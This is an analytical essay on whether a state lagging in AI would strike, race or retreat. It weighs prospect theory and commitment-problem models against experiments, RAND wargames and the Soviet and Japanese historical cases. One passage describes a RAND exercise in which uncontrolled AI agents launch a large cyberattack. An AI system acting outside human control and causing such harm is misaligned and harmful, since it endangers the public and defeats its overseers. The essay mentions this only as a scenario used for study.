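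No leader has practised facing a permanent AI lag, so the students' first attempts may be the better guide. In those attempts, they fought over only 43 per cent of the good offers that they should have refused according to the model. Analysts should therefore treat war as more likely, but not certain, when the expected shift exceeds the threshold for war.

Tingley mentions independent work by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, who used another model and also found that a longer future led to more wasteful outcomes. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* (2016), Reed, Clark and colleagues randomly assigned the commitment problem itself, so its effect can be separated from the fighting that would have happened anyway. Tingley's design can't do this because power shifted in both versions.

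### Whether the gambling results hold up

One question in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper closely resembles the lagging state's choice. They asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble lost 3,200 on average, yet 92 per cent preferred it.

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting only the currencies. The original result held for 94 per cent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons that the theory depends on, though the effects were somewhat weaker. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to one country or to the 1970s. But the questions, like the originals, were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by gambling.

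The weaker effects bring prospect theory's prediction for the lagging state closer to the benchmark. Suppose the exponents in the value and weighting functions were halfway between the values for Tversky and Kahneman's median student and those for a risk-neutral person. If the lag is certain and a strike has an even chance of failing, the largest loss from failure that the state would risk would then fall from 2.45d to 2.13d, barely above the benchmark's 2.00d.

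Researchers agree less about λ, the strength of loss aversion. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a margin of error from 1.82 to 2.10. *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts*, by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, used a much smaller set of experiments on risky choices and estimated λ at 1.31, with a margin from 1.10 to 1.53. Both figures are below the median student's 2.25, and their margins don't overlap.

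The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out of the choice between a certain lag and a strike, so the disagreement about its value matters only for predicting how much leaders calm down once they accept the lag and how hard they are to bargain with.

| Estimate of λ | Largest added loss leaders would risk after accepting the lag | What they must get in return for a concession worth 1 to them |
|---|---|---|
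| 2.25 (median student) | 0.36d | 2.5 |
| 1.96 (Brown and colleagues) | 0.43d | 2.1 |
| 1.31 (Walasek and colleagues) | 0.67d | 1.4 |

Even on the lowest estimate, leaders would risk an added loss of 1.45d before acceptance and less than half that after it. The prediction about bargaining is less certain. If leaders want in return only 1.4 times what they give up, loss aversion is a minor obstacle to an agreement, and an analyst who sees talks fail should look first for a commitment problem.

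### Politicians and cabinets

Politicians might be less prone to these effects than students, because they have practice at making risky decisions and competition may have removed the worst decision-makers. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis tested this in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (2017) by giving a few dozen members of the Dutch parliament a set of gambles for money and some invented political dilemmas. The politicians departed from expected-utility theory, the standard rational account of choice under risk, in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did.

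Lior Sheffer and colleagues found stronger effects in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, a 2018 study of serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One task tested whether describing the same options differently changes people's choices. In the standard version, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people choose a certain outcome when it is described as saving 200 people, but gamble when it is described as 400 deaths. The description strongly influenced the politicians too.

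Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians were more likely than ordinary citizens to put more resources into a failing project and to stick with a policy they were told was the status quo. Both habits would make a lagging state more likely to keep racing than to strike or give up. A government that had spent ten years and a great deal of money on catching up might keep spending long after its leaders privately doubted they could succeed. An observer could easily mistake this for a sign that the leaders still had hope, and so underestimate q.

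The two studies disagree about how closely politicians resemble everyone else, perhaps because one used gambles for small sums and the other used choices between public policies. Neither found that politicians are immune to these effects. Linde and Vis also found that politicians' reference point depended more on votes than on policy. This may not apply to Chinese leaders, who, unlike the politicians in these studies, do not have to win elections. If leaders in a one-party state are similar, though, they might measure losses from their own standing at home, and an analyst who coded only statements about the national AI gap would miss this.

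In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer collected 162 cases in which researchers had tried the same experimental treatment on political elites and on the public. The two groups usually responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. Kertzer also examined 43 years of foreign policy opinion surveys and found that many differences in attitude between elites and the public came from who the elites were rather than what they knew.

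An analyst can therefore trust the direction of an experimental effect more than its size. Tingley makes a similar point about the commitment-problem experiment. He cites research showing that conservatives are more willing to support preventive war, so a sample with more conservatives might fight more often. But he sees no reason they would respond differently to a longer future.

The studies of politicians still tested people one at a time. Levy had considered it unproven that such findings carry over to small groups, and Kertzer and three colleagues reported three large experiments on the question in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. The groups were as willing as individuals to gamble when facing losses, and groups with one member in charge did not differ significantly from groups of equals.

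That weakens the claim that collective decision-making removes the bias. It doesn't show that Chinese institutions would fail to restrain a leader, because experimental participants have no ministries to defend or careers at risk.

### What players do in games about AI

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which people respond to a simulated crisis caused by advanced AI, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people, whom RAND selects for their careers and knowledge, spend two hours on a crisis that unfolds in two turns. In many exercises they play the senior members of the US National Security Council. They discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, then recommend a response to the president.

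The exercise most relevant to a lagging state is Two Moonshots, which had been run six times when *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. If the groups were the usual size, between 60 and 96 people took part. In the first turn, the players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claimed it had already reached AGI and asked the US government for support.

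The players often recommended racing, through more investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving American companies access to government data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to hold back China's programme or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

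Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, and one so fast that it would have to bypass normal government procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might make a crisis with China more dangerous.

Those results fit Copeland's theory, in which leaders accept more risk as the decline they expect becomes deeper and harder to avoid. They fit commitment-problem models equally well, because a lasting advantage is a large shift in power. They would also fit the loss-aversion accounts if the players regarded American leadership as something they already had and could lose. The exercise therefore supports the theories' shared claim that expectations about AI drive the willingness to take risks, but it can't show which theory is right.

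It can't fully establish even that, because RAND didn't assign the beliefs at random. A player's hawkish view of China may have led them both to expect a lasting advantage and to recommend an aggressive response, without the expectation causing the recommendation.

The players also represented the United States, and they learned of a Chinese plan before they learned of any Chinese success. They were closer to a leading state that fears being overtaken than to a state that expects to stay behind. Burdette and Demelash argue that the leader may be the more dangerous of the two, which would still make this case worth studying. But it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to a permanent American lead.

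Rich Girven writes in a RAND article that even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and geopolitical uncertainty. The players had to decide whether to believe both the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim. Real leaders would have more time and better intelligence, but they would face the same problem.

Another exercise, Robot Insurgency, bears on sabotage. Smith and colleagues summarise four runs in which the players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin and learned only in the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A lagging state might conclude that it could sabotage its rival and escape punishment while the rival argued about who was responsible. It might also suffer retaliation for an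 attack it had nothing to do with.

The exercises come closer to a cabinet meeting than experiments on individuals do, but they encourage players to act. Each begins with an emergency and provides a list of options, and no player loses anything if a recommendation leads to war. The runs of Robot Insurgency had no Chinese team to make offers or respond to them, so they can't test whether a bargain would have held. RAND designed the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would want in a crisis. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policy to later analysis of more runs.

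Intelligence Rising, an older strategic simulation game (Gruetzemacher and Avin, 2025), does include lagging governments. Teams play technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers had become more concerned about this over time. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development in the game but did not stop it, and they made relations less stable. An attacker hoping to delay the leader might therefore gain little time and make war more likely.

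This is the most direct evidence that people in the lagging state's position may choose to strike. But "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in thirty. The game is also about AI powerful enough to transform the world, so players don't need to ask whether the technology will work, which is the question most likely to hold back a real government. The game can show that a strike seems reasonable to people who believe in a decisive AI lead, but not how likely Chinese leaders are to believe in one.

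RAND's newer game, Breakwater, is about preventive attack itself. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, April 2026) explains that either competitor might attack the other's AI programme to secure a lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first. RAND wants to know when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or military force, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect their appetite for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. These questions correspond closely to certainty, depth and speed. RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so analysts should use them to design tests and not as results.

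A game like this could distinguish between the theories if its organisers changed one thing at a time. They could tell some lagging teams that they were 90 per cent likely to stay behind and others that they were certain to. They could describe the same position to some teams as a lost place at the frontier and to others as a secure second place. The loss-aversion accounts predict a much larger difference in behaviour in both comparisons than the rationalist theories do. Every team would also need peaceful options as detailed as the violent ones, so that restraint didn't feel like failing to play.

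The number of games would matter as much as the design. Suppose the difference between two versions was as large as the one Tingley found, with 61 per cent of teams attacking in one and 35 per cent in the other. By the usual statistical standards, the organisers would need about 57 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting it. That is far more than the four or six runs behind each of the Day After AGI reports, but an organisation that has already run hundreds of simulations could easily run that many.

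## Checking the predictions against past technological lags

Players in a crisis game lose nothing if they choose war, but Japanese leaders in 1941 and Soviet leaders in the 1980s could have lost their countries. Both groups expected to fall further behind a richer and more advanced rival. Japan attacked the United States, while the Soviet Union cut its forces and gave up its empire. The Soviet case is the closer match to an AI lag because the Soviet Union was a nuclear power falling behind in microelectronics, the technology behind modern computers.

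The table codes each government's beliefs from what its leaders and advisers said before they acted. It splits the Soviet case in two because the leaders and their fears changed.

| | Soviet Union, 1981–84 | Soviet Union, 1986–88 | Japan, autumn 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty (q) | High and rising | Nearly certain under existing policies, lower if reform worked | Nearly certain |
| Depth (d) | Possibly national destruction, if weakness invited an American attack | Loss of superpower status | Loss of empire and great-power rank |
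| Expected speed | Several years | By about 2000 | Two to three years |
| Reference point | Military parity with the United States | A place as one of two superpowers | Present position, including conquests in China |
| Action | Higher military readiness | A build-up, then unilateral cuts | War |

### The Soviet lag in microelectronics

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff until September 1984, gave the best-known warnings. In a May 1984 newspaper interview, he said that accurate, long-range conventional weapons would soon come close to nuclear weapons in their effects. In 1992, the journalist Leslie Gelb recalled Ogarkov telling him in 1983 that the Soviet Union couldn't catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondering whether that would require a political one. The 1984 interview is better evidence of what Ogarkov thought at the time, because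 Gelb published his account after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

If Gelb remembered correctly, Ogarkov was describing a decline in what Copeland calls potential power, because an economy that couldn't produce modern computers would keep falling behind.

The figures in Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) suggest that Ogarkov had good reason to worry. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8,668,000, about 170 times as many. In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Military spending took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share.

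Some senior Soviet officers wanted to race. General Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, recalled a plan to put large sums and the best scientists into microelectronics, as the country had once done for nuclear weapons. But the nuclear effort took place in the 1950s, when the Soviet economy was growing fast. By the 1980s, when the generals wanted a similar crash programme, the economy was stagnating and the country was less able to afford one.

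### The war scare and the KGB's computer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the new US government was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. Advisers had reportedly persuaded him that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and scientific expertise. The KGB ordered its agents abroad to look for signs of an attack, and the alarm peaked in 1983 and 1984.

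The KGB also used a computer model, VRYAN, to judge the danger. The fullest account is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The KGB began running the model in 1979, and about 200 employees entered its data. It combined 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model scored Soviet power on a scale that set American power at 100.

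| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board adds, after a redacted passage, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low. But the Board found no evidence that Soviet leaders had connected the model to any military plan, and could not tell how much the model influenced them.

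Although the Board calls this attack pre-emptive, a strike triggered by a ratio of power would be preventive unless the leaders also had signs that an attack was coming. The KGB blurred the distinction by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, which made falling far enough behind a warning of attack in itself.

A threshold of this kind fits the rationalist theories, in which leaders fight once they expect to fall far enough. The Board also mentions later intelligence that many Soviet officials under Andropov had discussed a desperate first strike to "level the playing field". That sounds more like gambling to recover a loss, as the loss-aversion accounts predict. Since there is no evidence that the score ever reached 40, we can't tell from the war scare which motive would have prevailed.

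The fall to 40 may also have been years away. If Soviet relative power had followed only the one-point gap in economic growth, it would have taken about 12 years to fall from 45 to 40. But the model also counted military strength, which new American weapons could change much faster.

The fear was understandable because Soviet forces were vulnerable. Normally only 15 to 18 per cent of their missile submarines were on patrol or on their way there, and no bombers stood ready to take off immediately. The Soviets calculated that new American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow about eight minutes after detection. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required.

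Soviet leaders responded mainly by making their forces harder to destroy. Before 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to launch their missiles within four hours of an order. By the mid-1980s they could do it in 20 minutes. The government also completed new radars and satellites to detect an attack. This supports Fearon's expectation that a nuclear power will repair its deterrent before it considers war, though faster launches leave less time to discover a false alarm.

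Such an alarm nearly had serious consequences in November 1983, when NATO practiced releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge did not respond, which the Board thinks reduced the danger. The episode supports Copeland's argument that a crisis can lead declining states into a war their leaders would not choose.

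American analysts disagreed about whether Soviet leaders were afraid. In 1984 the intelligence agencies dismissed the talk of war as propaganda, but six years later the Board concluded that the fear had been genuine. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years trying to get the Board's report released, accepts that conclusion, and in a separate collection of documents it suggests that Soviet leaders were both posturing and afraid. Some historians complain that studies of the war scare rely too heavily on the same limited evidence.

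The secret military measures are better evidence of fear than the speeches, because measures kept secret could not serve as propaganda. But a careful general might have ordered them without expecting an attack. An article published by the CIA argues that Soviet leaders wanted the KGB's warnings so that they could strike the new American missile sites first. If so, they held back because the warnings never seemed clear enough.

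### From a build-up to retrenchment

In December 1984, a few months before he became Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev said that only faster economic growth would let the country enter the next millennium as a great power. At first he tried to speed up growth and compete militarily at the same time. He planned higher military spending, escalated the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to allies in the developing world, assuming a faster-growing economy would pay for it all.

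In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that another round of the arms race would be beyond the Soviet Union's capabilities, "and we will lose it". This comes close to saying that racing could not close the gap. He concluded that the Soviet Union had to prevent the next round.

By 1988 Gorbachev's plan to speed up the economy had failed, and the budget deficit had grown from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent of output since 1986. That December he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The government had legalised foreign investment in 1987, for the first time since the 1920s, and now let foreigners hold majority stakes in joint ventures.

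Brooks and Wohlforth attribute this change mainly to economic causes. Gorbachev's predecessors had already capped the growth of military spending and ruled out sending troops into Poland in 1980–81. By the 1980s Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, which made it much harder for an isolated country to keep up in electronics. Many hard-liners agreed. Valery Boldin, who later joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev, blamed the lag partly on the Soviet Union's lack of access to world markets.

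English objects in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that this neglects the reformers whose ideas shaped the new policy. The best evidence against this objection is that enough hard-liners went along with Gorbachev for the change to succeed. If ideas had determined how leaders saw the lag, the hard-liners should have wanted very different policies. But their cooperation doesn't show that another leader would have made concessions as early or as generously.

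Copeland's theory can explain the Soviet retreat, but only if the explanation also takes nuclear weapons into account. The Soviet Union was declining in a bipolar world, with forces roughly equal to its rival's, and under the theory a second-ranked power may attack in those conditions. Wohlforth argues that standard realist theories instead predicted that Moscow would appease the stronger superpower, and the case supports him on that point.

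Copeland could reply that hard-line policy no longer offered any hope. In the earlier worked example, accepting a severe lag gave a 0.19 chance of survival. A hard-line policy that couldn't make the lag less likely but might cause an accidental nuclear war would lower that chance to about 0.15, so leaders who cared only about survival would do better to give way.

According to Responsible Statecraft, Copeland also thinks the lifting of American sanctions played a crucial role in helping Gorbachev end the Cold War. Soviet leaders certainly knew that Western governments would not relax controls on technology until Moscow moderated its foreign policy. But they began major cuts without any solid guarantee of Western technology, and the cuts would have saved money even if none had arrived. Trade was probably an additional reason to retreat but not enough to explain the retreat by itself.

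The commitment-problem models fit the order of events better. They predict that a declining state will accept worse terms as its position weakens if a nuclear war is certain to destroy more than it could win. Soviet leaders first hoped to compete more cheaply, then made concessions hoping the West would reciprocate, and finally accepted an outcome in which NATO survived intact. Secure nuclear weapons also limited how far the United States could exploit these concessions, so Soviet leaders had less need to trust American promises.

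Powell's separate argument about the cost of deterrence also fits, though that cost might have led to war instead. Deterrence was a much heavier burden for the Soviet Union than for the United States, but Soviet leaders reduced the burden because war would have been worse.

The loss-aversion accounts fit the years before 1988 best. Gorbachev began by putting more resources into commitments that were already failing, as experiments on politicians would lead us to expect. Vadim Medvedev, a member of the Politburo, recalled that leaders gave up their habit of putting defence first only when economic problems became extremely acute. But governments always need time to recognise a trend and change course, so the delay isn't strong evidence of loss aversion.

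Those accounts have more trouble explaining what happened next. Between 1986 and 1988, Soviet leaders became more certain that they were losing. They still hoped to remain one of two superpowers, so they had not accepted the loss. According to those accounts, the change from a likely loss to a certain one should have made them more willing to take military risks, but they took fewer.

A supporter of loss aversion could say that the concessions were themselves the gamble, and Brooks and Wohlforth do call unilateral concessions a far riskier strategy than the one they replaced. But if both attacking and retreating can count as gambling, the theory must specify beforehand which one leaders will choose. Until it does, the Soviet retreat favours the commitment-problem models, but only on how the leaders retreated, because every theory predicted that they would avoid a nuclear war that would ruin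 them.

### Japan's closing window

Japan in 1941 had less time. That summer the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil and left it with stocks for about two years. Congress had already approved a huge expansion of the American navy. Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet had about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in late 1941, and they expected the ratio to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

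The records of the leaders' conferences, translated in Nobutaka Ike's *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), are good evidence of how Japan's leaders saw their position. On 1 November the finance minister asked when Japan could go to war and win. The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Nagano Osami, answered that it had to be now, because the time for war would not come later. Four days later the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, said that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Tojo had earlier refused to withdraw from China, arguing that withdrawal would throw away what the war there had won.

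Nagano's answer almost exactly matches the logic that Levy sums up as "better now than later". Both rationalist theories can explain the timing, since Japan's chances were as good as they would ever be. But the world was multipolar and Japan was weaker than the United States, so Copeland's original theory does not easily explain why Japan fought at all. A supporter of the theory could reply that Germany was already tying down most of Japan's other possible enemies.

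Copeland's later work on trade fits better. According to the H-Diplo/ISSF review of the book, the theory depends on the trade leaders expect in future, not the trade they have now. Japanese leaders expected to get American oil only on terms that meant losing their position in China, so they could see both war and peace as threats to Japan's security.

Commitment-problem models can help explain why the two governments couldn't trade oil for a partial withdrawal. Suppose, with invented figures, that Japan had a 30 per cent chance of winning, that its leaders were 95 per cent sure this would fall to 10 per cent within a year, that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting, and that the discount factor was 0.9. The expected fall in Japan's chance of winning, after discounting, is 0.17. If the United States could dictate terms later, war is certain when this figure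 is above 0.08, so Japan fights. If the United States would instead leave Japan what the two had saved by not fighting, the threshold rises to 0.26, and war is no longer certain.

The answer therefore depends on how Japanese leaders expected the United States to use its advantage. They had some reason to expect harsh terms, because the United States had already cut off their oil and could do it again. Withdrawing from China might also have weakened Japan's position in the next dispute.

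Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, tested the loss-aversion explanation directly. They analysed transcripts of the Japanese leaders' deliberations before the attack on Pearl Harbor to see whether the reference point affected the group's willingness to take risks. Their results were consistent with prospect theory. This matters because the evidence comes from a real government deciding whether to go to war.

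Nagano had described the choice similarly in early September, when he compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation but might be saved by a dangerous one. Suppose the leaders thought that decline was certain, that a war had a 75 per cent chance of failing, and that defeat would be 1.5 times as bad as decline. Risk-neutral leaders would wait, but loss-averse leaders would fight, because at those odds they accept a defeat up to 1.7 times as bad as decline.

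The transcripts don't show whether Japan's leaders were loss-averse in this sense. A leader who wasn't loss-averse would also have described waiting as ruinous if it was. Those who wanted war also had reason to make peace sound hopeless, so they may have described the choice this way because they had already decided. Nobody at the conferences gave odds precise enough to show that they fell in the range where the theories predict different choices.

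Japan's decision not to attack the Soviet Union in 1941 slightly supports prospect theory. After Germany invaded in June, some Japanese leaders wanted to join in. The government chose to wait until the odds improved, then dropped the idea for that year. It was cautious about a chance to gain territory from a weakened enemy, but a few months later it attacked a much stronger one to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts. However, the oil embargo had also made a southern war more urgent and a northern one harder to supply.

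The Japanese case therefore favors the loss-aversion accounts only slightly over the rationalist theories. The closing window explains why Japan's leaders chose December 1941, and both sets of theories can explain why they felt they had to choose. The loss-aversion accounts better explain why they accepted poor odds and were reluctant to give up gains they had made only a few years earlier.

### How often declining powers fight

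Two cases can't show how often declining powers attack. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped in the economic rankings. The declining power retrenched, by reducing its commitments or military spending, in at least 11 and perhaps as many as 15 of them (61 to 83 per cent).

This helps fill the gap left by Copeland's choice of cases. An analyst who knew nothing about a great power except that it was losing ground should expect it to cut back. Britain's economy, for example, grew by 56 per cent between 1893 and 1913 while Germany's grew by 90 per cent, and Brooks and Wohlforth describe how Britain responded by reducing its commitments and improving relations with its rivals.

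The result doesn't refute any of the theories. Most economic declines meet neither Copeland's conditions for major war nor those of the commitment-problem models. The result fits the loss-aversion accounts somewhat less well, because they predict that leaders will be slow to adjust to losses, and most of these governments did adjust. But a drop in economic rank isn't the same as a lag that leaders consider permanent.

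Researchers can also ask whether expected shifts in power make war more likely. This is difficult because they must measure what leaders expected, not just what happened. Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), used a statistical model to forecast states' future power, and from that their chances of winning a future war. The better a state's forecast chances, the more likely another state was to start a war against it.

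That is good evidence for the motive all these theories share, but weaker evidence about any one decision, because wars are rare. If war began in one pair of states in 1,000 each year, and an expected shift tripled the risk (both figures are invented), 997 pairs in 1,000 would still be at peace. A statistical forecast may also differ from what leaders believed, and the difference can be large, as it was with Soviet intelligence in the early 1980s.

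Even in a rationalist theory, the certainty and depth of a decline may matter separately. In the simplest commitment-problem model, only their product matters. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) adds a government's need to borrow, and in its model the most dangerous shifts in power are less probable but more extreme. This is nearly the opposite of the certainty effect. The study's historical evidence covers pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992, but it supports a different result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. The claim about extreme shifts is not yet an established pattern.

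The model nonetheless suggests another reason to worry, which is that AI might give one state overwhelming power, even though it probably won't. An analyst who looked only for signs that Chinese leaders were certain of a lag could miss this reason.

### What nuclear weapons and AI change

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to give the Soviet case more weight than the Japanese one. Japanese leaders could hope that the United States would tire of a distant war and negotiate. A Chinese leader who attacked the American homeland would risk losing most of China's cities within hours. Soviet leaders faced a similar risk for decades, and even those who feared an American attack put their effort into warning and readiness.

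But nuclear weapons limit what we can conclude from the Soviet case. They made war so destructive that Soviet leaders might have held back whatever they believed about their decline and whatever reference point they used to judge losses. Japan faced no such deterrent, so we can learn more from its decision about motives than about what a nuclear power would do. A lagging state that thought sabotage would never lead to nuclear war might be closer to Japan's position than to the Soviet Union's.

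AI could advance faster than microelectronics did. Soviet leaders watched their position weaken over about a decade, which gave them time to try reform, see it fail and then change course. If AI research began to speed itself up, Chinese leaders might have only months, and their position would be more like Japan's.

China also has less to gain from retreat than the Soviet Union had. Soviet leaders could save money by ending subsidies to Eastern Europe and cutting an enormous army. China has no comparable empire to give up, and few of its leaders would see a concession on Taiwan as a saving. It might instead spend less on the most advanced models and concentrate on using cheaper ones, but that would help only if lagging in advanced models did not threaten its security.

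Soviet leaders hoped that better relations would bring Western investment and technology. The leading AI state might sell China finished products but refuse to share the chips and research methods that kept it ahead. Conciliation would then bring China less than Gorbachev had hoped to gain from it.

China's economy, however, is much stronger than the Soviet economy was. Soviet weakness in computers came with stagnation, bad harvests and falling life expectancy, so Soviet leaders had reasons to retreat that were unrelated to the arms race. A country that was behind in AI but strong in manufacturing could keep racing for much longer. The Soviet precedent therefore makes a planned attack by China look unlikely, but gives little reason to expect China to give up the race as the Soviet Union did.
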